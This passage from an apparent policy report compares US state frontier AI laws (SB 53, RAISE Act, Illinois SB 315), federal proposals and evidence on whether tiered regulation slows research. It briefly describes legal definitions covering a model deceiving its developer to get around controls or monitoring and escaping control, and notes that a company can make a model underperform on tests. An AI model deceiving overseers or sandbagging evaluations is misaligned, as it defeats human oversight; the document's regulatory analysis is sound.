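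Adding up answers creates a different problem. Suppose a questionnaire gives up to 10 points each for the number of people affected, the harm from a mistake, and the difficulty of reversing it. Suppose also that level 3 starts at 16 points and level 4 at 23. These questions and figures are invented, not Canada's.

| Decision | People affected | Harm | Difficulty of reversing | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
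| Cutting a housing benefit | 9 | 7 | 7 | 23 | 4 |
| Deporting a refugee | 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 3 |

The deportation system gets the lighter duties because it makes fewer decisions, although each mistake could lead to someone's death. A drafter could prevent this by putting any system with an answer of 10 on harm in the top level, whatever its total. If the department that wants the system also fills in the form, it has an incentive to score low, just as Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a high capability level. Someone outside the department should therefore check the answers.

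Canada's levels also cover less than the EU's. They apply only to government decisions, so the Milan company's hiring tool would get no level if the company sold it to a private employer in Toronto.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a national policy that grades AI risk. Such grades describe risk, but they bind developers only if a law or regulator attaches duties to them.

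## Why do US frontier AI laws count computing power and revenue instead of capability?

The EU defines its upper tier of models by capability and uses training compute as a stand-in. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set their tiers by compute and revenue rather than capability, so nobody has to test a model to determine its developer's tier. The laws apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for developers that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

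Legislators like compute and revenue thresholds because a company can work out its tier before it starts training, outsiders can check it, and small companies avoid the heavier duties. But a dangerous model can fall below either threshold. The laws in all three states mainly require companies to publish documents, so this gap matters less there than it would if the government had the power to stop a model, as some in Congress now propose.

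### An executive order and a veto

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the higher threshold. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's. None of the three states kept the lower threshold, even though a specialised model may be dangerous with far less compute.

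California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or over $500 million in damage, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. Critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so the threshold would eventually cover far more than frontier models. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the model cost at least $100 million to train. Under *SB 1047*, a state agency would also have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation.

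Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

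Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The threshold was no better at detecting small, dangerous models than it had been in 2024. The main change was in the duties it triggered. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't include SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care. People will accept a crude threshold more readily if the companies it covers have lighter duties.

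This lighter approach has spread. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### Three laws with the same scope

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with training costs of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that adopted California's definitions. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

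The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The statutes do share these elements, but they differ on deadlines, fees and audits. The table follows the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

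| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with over 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $500 million in revenue last year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | A short public report on each new model; critical safety incidents reported within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Same as New York |
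| Extra duties of large ones | A public safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports on risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
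| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Revising the thresholds | A state department makes recommendations every year from 2027 | A new state office can recommend changes every year from 2028 | The state's emergency agency can recommend changes every year from 2029 |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish its report and disclose incidents, but the attorney general can't fine it under these clauses if it doesn't.

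According to Dunne (2026), the laws seem to be deliberately coordinated, with California's providing for transparency, New York's for an oversight office and Illinois's for an audit. A developer whose models are available across the country has to comply with all three, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

None of the laws lets an official change the thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that any change in California has to go back to the Legislature. New York's office may write rules and add reporting requirements, but the Act does not expressly let it change the compute or revenue figures. SB 1047 would have been more flexible, and the EU's Act also is, because it lets the Commission amend the compute threshold itself.

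The thresholds may need changing soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If legislators do nothing, the revenue threshold should limit the burden on newcomers, because those with little revenue would have only the lighter duties. However, a fixed $500 million threshold will also cover more companies as the industry grows.

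### Capability levels return through the framework

Compute and revenue determine who the laws apply to, but some of the duties in those laws concern capability. Each large frontier developer has to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the statutes, these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so developers can use several levels of capability but don't have to.

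A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

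Developers, rather than the state, set the capability thresholds for such a risk. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer that ignores its own thresholds.

This spares legislators from defining capability levels that might be out of date within a year, but companies can still change their own thresholds. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could have rewritten its policy in February 2026 as long as it gave reasons. The rule improves on a voluntary policy because a company that drops a commitment without disclosing it breaks the law.

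The state laws also cover models that never go on sale, which the EU's Act may miss. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. If the developer is large, its framework must cover risks from its own use of its models, and it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months.

Incident reporting is much narrower. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, one requires catastrophic harm and two require death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have to fit the fourth definition to be reportable, and OpenAI and the state could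 easily disagree about whether it did.

### The case for proxies

SB 53 summarizes the case for proxies well in its instructions to the department that will review the definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the run's length. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed. If training uses 40% of this capacity, a cluster of 20,000 chips performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second.

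A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it uses 8 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is below the 10^26 threshold, so the developer isn't covered. The cluster would cross the threshold after about 145 days. A manager can do this calculation before training starts, and an official can check it using the electricity bills and chip invoices.

Capability test results come later than compute counts and are easier to dispute. A company can also make a model underperform in a test without making the model any worse. It could stay under the compute threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model would then be less capable than the company wanted, which is an acceptable outcome for the regulator.

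Revenue is even simpler, because most companies already have to calculate it for tax. The laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company knows on 1 January whether it will be above the threshold for the next 12 months.

Proxies also exempt most small businesses from the laws. SB 53's findings say that legislation should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". On the assumptions above, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Anyone who can spend this much on one model can afford to publish its release date and intended uses, which is most of what the lower tier requires.

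### What the proxies miss

The main objection is that a model's training compute doesn't always match its capability. One of several reasons is that algorithms improve. Suppose that training a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP this year, and that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. Next year the same capability would take 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with that much compute would be just as dangerous, but the law would not cover it.

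Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, has a similar effect. The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. They don't mention the compute that went into a separate model whose answers became the training data. A rival could therefore buy millions of answers from a frontier model, train its own model on them with 10^25 FLOP, and have no duties under these laws.

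Developers can also improve results by using more compute when a model runs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort than at medium effort, with the same training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so their capabilities and risks depend on the whole system and the computing power behind it.

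The laws cover only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use, so narrow models are excluded. A model that only designs viruses would fall outside all three laws, however much compute its training took.

A revenue threshold can also leave developers of highly capable models in the lower tier. A company with $5 billion from investors but no revenue is in that tier, even if its model is the best in the world. A company whose revenue rises from $100 million to $3 billion during 2027 stays there until January 2028, and it could release several models before then.

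In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. That is reasonable for a first law, provided someone notices when those risks emerge.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model threshold and apply frontier AI rules to large companies. They suggest a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. They compare this to American financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly and regulators supervise the firm.

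A company's total spending doesn't depend on how it divides its compute between training and running models, or on how many models it combines in one product. An efficient new algorithm might let a company train a dangerous model for less, but a company at the frontier will probably spend the savings on a better model. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, and the regulator could get to know each of them.

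Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. An employee might sell a secret training method or sabotage the software that monitors the company's AI agents. A rule that applies to companies can require them to protect against both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, and that a regulator will learn more from a company's activities as a whole than from a report on each product.

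They don't claim that this should replace every other kind of rule. Their proposal leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and they accept that some uses of AI may need new laws.

The most obvious objection to counting computing power and revenue is that a small company may build something dangerous, especially by distilling or modifying somebody else's model. Supporters can answer that the most dangerous capabilities usually appear first at the companies with the most money, so regulators would have some warning before smaller companies caught up. But that warning doesn't help much if the smaller companies have no legal duties.

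Spending is also easier to dispute than compute. A carmaker might spend billions on self-driving software, or a bank large sums on fraud detection. A threshold based on all AI research spending would cover both, although neither builds frontier models. Lawmakers could count only research on general-purpose models, but they would then have to define those models, which is part of the problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

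Others think the focus on developers is too narrow. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. For example, a power company can disconnect its control systems from the internet, which a model's developer can't do for it.

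The state laws are a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies. A developer is covered if it trains a model with enough computing power, and its duties increase if its revenue is high enough. Many of those duties concern the company's general conduct, such as its security and internal controls. The compute threshold keeps out carmakers and banks, but it can also miss capable models that are small and efficient.

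### A laboratory, a start-up and a large developer

Suppose a laboratory at a private university in Chicago trains a model on 500 H100 chips for 90 days. On the earlier assumptions, the training uses about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a sixtieth of the threshold. The laboratory would have to run the same chips for about 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A start-up in Texas has revenue of $40 million. It might build a legal research tool on another company's model, or raise enough money to train its own model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A large developer in San Francisco has revenue of $8 billion and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Both companies offer their models or tools in all three states.

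| Developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Start-up using another company's model | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Start-up training its own model | Short report on the model; incidents within 15 days | Short report; incidents within 72 hours | Short report; incidents within 72 hours |
| Large developer | Framework, risk summaries and internal-use reports as well | The same, plus disclosure statement and costs | The same, plus disclosure statement, fee and, from 2028, framework and audit |

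The laboratory and the tool-building start-up have no obligations under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that in New York a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models.

The start-up that trains its own model has to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. It doesn't have to write a safety framework or say whether it tested the model's ability to help with weapons. These lighter requirements would apply even if its model were more dangerous than the large developer's.

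The laws are less clear about fine-tuning. Suppose the start-up downloads a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^23 of its own. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so their laws don't cover the start-up. Illinois left out the wording about who used the compute, and its definition of a frontier model includes compute from the original training run. A court would probably still decide that the Illinois law doesn't cover the start-up, but the start-up might have to pay a lawyer to be sure.

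If the start-up's revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. It would then need a framework in all three states, and Illinois would also require it to hire an auditor from 90 days after that date. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the company or be paid according to the result. The audit covers compliance with the Act, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's capability thresholds are sensible.

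The university's position would change sharply if a donor gave it enough compute to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A university with a large hospital could become a large frontier developer with its first such model, because the revenue test counts all of a developer's revenue, including tuition fees and hospital bills. California's law and the main provisions of the Illinois law don't exempt universities. But a state university might argue that it isn't a "person" under the Illinois law, because that law's definition ends with nongovernmental organisations.

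New York exempts academic research, but only at accredited colleges and universities in the state. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A university laboratory in Chicago that offered a model to New Yorkers would not be exempt, even though a Cornell laboratory offering the same model would be. The other states could copy the academic exemption and extend it to universities anywhere.

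### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but several proposals were circulating in early December 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier model rules in one early draft, the Great American AI Act, closely tracked the state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, and put it in charge of a system of independent auditors.

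Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties vary with the developer's size and that coverage depends on substantial investment in AI research and development. This is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. A company with no revenue but billions in research spending would be in California's lower tier, but a federal test of this kind could put it in the top tier.

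The bill was also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, but that part is now in doubt. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties that cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work.

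The new duties matter for the choice of trigger because compute and revenue are weak evidence of whether a company has automated its research. Someone would have to measure that automation directly, and METR's attempt to do so at Anthropic showed how hard it is.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so unless the FRONTIER Act passes by early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

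Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

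This bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, which the states avoided having to define. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether they would define those capabilities with tests or use compute instead. They were still discussing how much power the government should have. Thune and Cruz will lose their roles as majority leader and committee chair when Democrats take control of the Senate, which may change the bill or end it.

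### Using expected harm to halt a model

Compute is a poor basis for halting a model. It would make no sense to ban a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and allow one trained with 0.9 × 10^26 solely because of that difference. Anthropic's draft bill instead bases the power to halt a model on expected harm, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

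The states use these same figures to define catastrophic risk, and so to determine which dangers a company has to write about. Anthropic's draft would use them to help determine whether the government can stop the company.

The argument for a harm threshold is that it concerns what people are worried about. It would cover a small, efficient model that could start an epidemic and leave out an enormous one that couldn't. It also wouldn't need raising whenever chips became cheaper.

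It is hard to prove that a model meets a threshold for expected deaths. Suppose officials think a model has a 0.1% chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, which is enough for the government to halt the model. The company's experts put the chance at 0.04%, which gives 40 expected deaths, too few for the government to act. Nobody can measure such a small probability accurately enough to settle the disagreement.

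The word "expected" is also ambiguous, because it could mean "average" or "likely". A second model with a 50% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people would cause 30 deaths on average, which is below the threshold. But if "expected" means that an accident of that size is likely, the second model is a borderline case and the epidemic model, with its 0.1% chance, is clearly exempt. A drafter who is mainly worried about rare catastrophes should specify an average, or set a maximum probability for an incident of a given size.

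The threshold of 50 deaths could be too high or too low. A regulator would have to allow a model that it expected to kill 40 people, which would be hard to justify. But a popular medical chatbot might contribute to more than 50 deaths a year through bad advice while preventing thousands. The state laws avoid most of this problem by counting only single incidents of three kinds. A power to halt models needs similar limits, or a requirement to weigh the benefits.

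Some people oppose giving the government this kind of control. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues that the risks of AI are too varied for one licensing body and that licensing would concentrate too much power in it. He wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying safety claims. That could improve the evidence, but a private verifier can't order a company to stop unless a law gives its findings some force.

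The US government has already restricted access to frontier models without using any of these thresholds. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department cited national security in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

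The episode shows that a government can act quickly without a tier. Officials didn't need to wait for Congress, and they may have had secret intelligence that no published test would have captured. But Anthropic couldn't have known in advance from any published capability level or compute figure that its models would be suspended, nor could its competitors tell from one whether theirs would be next. Customers who relied on the models couldn't plan for the suspension or predict when it would end.

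Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. Informal talks also leave no public finding that a later company could rely on. If the models were dangerous in June, outsiders can't tell what made them safe enough a few weeks later. A statute could still let the government act quickly by allowing an emergency halt of, say, 14 days. The government would then have to publish its reasons, with secrets removed, and defend them in court.

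## Do tiered rules hold back research?

Tiered rules could slow researchers down in four ways, even though few will ever be ordered to halt a model. The evidence for each is different.

| Mechanism | What happens | Who has most to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Money and staff time go on tests, security and paperwork instead of experiments | Start-ups and university laboratories |
| Delay | A researcher has to wait for approval before starting | Large laboratories if a law requires approval before training; academics if it restricts access to models |
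| Legal uncertainty | Someone drops a lawful project because they can't tell what the law might hold them responsible for | Developers of open models, who can't control what other people do with them |
| Threshold avoidance | A developer keeps a project or a company small to stay in a lower tier | Companies just below a threshold |

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it hurts small organisations most. A €300,000 assessment would take 15% of a €2 million research budget but only 0.015% of a €2 billion one.

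Academics rarely train models large enough for frontier laws to cover, but many of them study open models, whose weights anybody can download. If a company keeps its weights private because of a law, a university laboratory can lose its research material even though the law places no requirements on the laboratory.

### The argument over SB 1047

In 2024 many researchers worried that SB 1047 would hold back research. The California bill would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce and an opponent of the bill, collected several of their objections. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that developers can't predict every use of their models and would pull back if the law punished them for failing to. She also objected to a "kill switch" that could shut a model down.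 She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete, and that computer science students would lose the open models they learn from.

Academics and students from seven University of California campuses, and students and junior researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement against the bill. They expected it to discourage open releases and thought its exemptions for open models inadequate. They also called the assessment of AI capabilities unscientific, an objection that would apply to any scale used to trigger rules.

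Most of these objections concern legal uncertainty, and the harm to academics would have been indirect. The final bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, far more than a university laboratory could spend. Researchers would have been harmed if companies worried about liability had withheld their weights, leaving no strong open model to study.

R Street's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* accepted that the bill wouldn't ban any existing open model, but predicted that it would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. The letter described these models as essential for safety research and for studying how models work internally. House Science Committee Democrats warned that much of the work on open models might move to another jurisdiction. The AI Alliance, which promotes open models, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that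 the bill contradicted its stated aim of keeping AI accessible to academics and start-ups.

Other academics wanted the governor to sign the bill. Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, pointed out that no model at the time reached the threshold. A developer would be liable only if its model had caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, if a search engine or weaker model couldn't have done the same, and if the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Many of the signatories use open models in their own research, and they include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI.

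They accepted that the bill might make developers more cautious about releasing weights, but didn't think this would be bad, because nobody can recall weights after a release. So the two sides disagreed less about whether the bill would deter some open releases than about whether those releases would have been worth the risk.

Li's fear about deletion was easier to answer, because the version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed applied its shutdown requirement only to models under the developer's control. A developer wouldn't have had to delete copies on other people's computers. Because the governor vetoed the bill, nobody found out whether companies would have withheld their weights.

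By 2026 the argument had shifted towards start-ups, especially in Europe. TechRound's *Experts Comment* relays the complaint that a three-person company selling a CV-screening tool has the same high-risk duties under the AI Act as a 10,000-person company selling the same tool. Some large developers have asked for stricter rules, as Anthropic's chief executive did in November, but they can afford the paperwork, so their support is weak evidence that the rules wouldn't harm smaller developers.

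### Pathogen research after the anthrax letters

Biology is a useful precedent because governments have restricted biological research itself. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Congress responded by tightening the rules on select agents, the listed germs and toxins that terrorists could use as weapons. Laboratories that kept them had to register and secure their samples, and everyone who handled them needed a government background check.

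In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a germ that isn't on the list. The first two columns of figures below are averages from their study, as reported by Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security*, and the last two are calculated from them.

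| Germ | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

Anthrax papers became 5.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers 2.3 times. But *Klebsiella* papers also became 1.5 times as expensive, so part of the increase had nothing to do with the rules. If we divide out that general increase, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

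Even the adjusted figures may overstate how much the rules held back research. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal studies under high containment. Funding also grew after 2001, and when a lot of money arrives quickly, some of it goes to weaker projects. Morse's objections are reasonable, although he has an interest in defending the rules, since he worked for the CDC, which helps enforce them, and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version.

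The field grew despite the rules. Scientists published more papers each year, new authors joined, and the work spread to more institutions. However, authors left the field faster than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs, and collaboration with foreign scientists declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

Scientists complained mainly about paperwork, expense and waiting. Morse reports that about 40% of respondents to a survey in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds to pay for compulsory security upgrades. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that when she arrived in 1998, she got access to the highest-security laboratory in about a month. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter the level below and begin training. The Army adds its own rules to the federal ones, so other laboratories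 may have had shorter waits.

There is also some evidence of legal uncertainty. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. At least two prominent scientists publicly gave up select-agent work, and it is not known how many others did so without announcing it.

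This study is better evidence against a single strict class than against tiers. At the time, the same security rules applied to every agent on the list, although some were far less dangerous than others. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it, and the government later put 13 agents in a new Tier 1. But the changes Morse lists are all extra duties for Tier 1, such as intrusion alarms and continuing checks on staff. Adding a stricter top tier doesn't help researchers who work with other agents unless their duties become lighter.

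The select-agent rules affect every scientist who handles the material, but the American frontier AI laws apply to the company that trains the model. The anthrax figures would be much more relevant to a law that required background checks for everyone with access to a powerful model's weights.

### Medical devices that moved down a class

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, has stronger evidence, because the rules became lighter for some products but stayed the same for similar ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. A company selling a Class I device generally only has to register. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and a Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence. In a survey of mostly young firms that Rogers cites, the average cost was $24 million for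 the Class II route and $75 million for Class III.

Rogers studied 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Before each move, patents on these devices followed much the same trend as patents on similar devices that stayed in their class. Afterward, patents and applications to sell new devices rose by at least 140% relative to the comparison groups, and by over 300% relative to some of them. The largest increases came from smaller firms with little experience of regulation.

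The effect was weaker when the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in the comparison Rogers prefers. One would expect this if the amount of regulation matters, since these companies had less of it to escape.

The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Before moving out of Class III, a typical device type had eight patents and one application a year. Discussing an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler put the gain at about 15 patents and 2.3 new devices a year.

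Applications jumped immediately after devices moved to a lower class. Medical devices take time to develop, so many of the first applications were probably for products that firms already had but couldn't justify taking through Class III approval. Patents rose gradually, which suggests that firms also began new research. The study can't separate the effect of lower costs from that of shorter delays, because moving to a lower class reduces both.

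Safety did not clearly worsen. Deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events rose after moves from Class III to II, but not by a statistically significant amount, and they fell after moves from Class II to I. Rogers attributes the fall partly to lawsuits, because firms without FDA clearance lost some legal protection and so had more reason to prevent injuries.

These results suggest that requiring approval before sale can suppress a lot of innovation, and that regulators should move products down a tier once they understand them. They don't support putting new frontier models in a light tier. The FDA had years of experience with the devices it moved down, and Rogers finds that moving a device type down while people are still discovering how it fails can increase the risk. The state frontier laws also don't require approval before release, so repealing them would probably increase innovation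 much less. A federal law that let the government block a model would be more like the FDA's device approval.

### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used records on 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 to see whether the threshold discouraged innovation.

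Larger firms are generally more likely to have a patent, but the share of firms with one falls sharply just below 50 employees. Since firms of that size might differ in other ways, Aghion and colleagues also looked at how exporters responded when foreign demand for their products grew. Most patented more, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as one would expect if they were reluctant to grow past the threshold.

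Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that, across the whole economy, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, lowering annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The negative effect was limited to incremental patents. A firm near the threshold that does innovate has a reason to attempt something big, since a major invention can take it well past 50 employees and make the extra duties worthwhile.

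The 5.7% depends on the model's assumptions, and the rules concern employment rather than technology. Aghion and colleagues also caution that they counted the rules' costs but not benefits such as job security.

Something similar could happen at the $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws. Suppose a frontier developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, and the duties of a large developer would cost it $5 million a year. Its profit would be $50 million at exactly $500 million in revenue, but would fall to $45 million just above the threshold and wouldn't return to $50 million until revenue reached $550 million. The developer would therefore have a reason to stay below the threshold if it expected slow growth, but not if it expected to double its revenue the next year.

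Developers could also avoid the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but they would usually have to give up a lot of compute. A French firm can grow by one employee at a time, whereas AI developers often use several times as much compute for each new model. If a developer triples its compute each time, its training runs might go from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to 9 × 10^25 and then 2.7 × 10^26. To stay below the threshold on the third run, it would have to give up nearly two-thirds of its planned compute and fall behind its competitors, which few developers would do to avoid publishing a safety framework.

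### What companies say the AI Act costs

The direct evidence on AI comes mainly from European companies. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* is a 2026 study that the Bavarian digital ministry paid for. Its researchers used a language model and legal experts to classify 628 German AI start-ups by their public descriptions. They could place 559 of them in a tier:

| Tier | Start-ups | Share |
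|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |

The institute contrasts the first row with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The 25.4% doesn't prove that the Commission was wrong, because the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any of its uses of AI was. Its sample averaged nearly four uses per start-up. If 7% of uses were high-risk and spread at random, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one (1 − 0.93^4). High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, so the real share of uses may well be above 7%.

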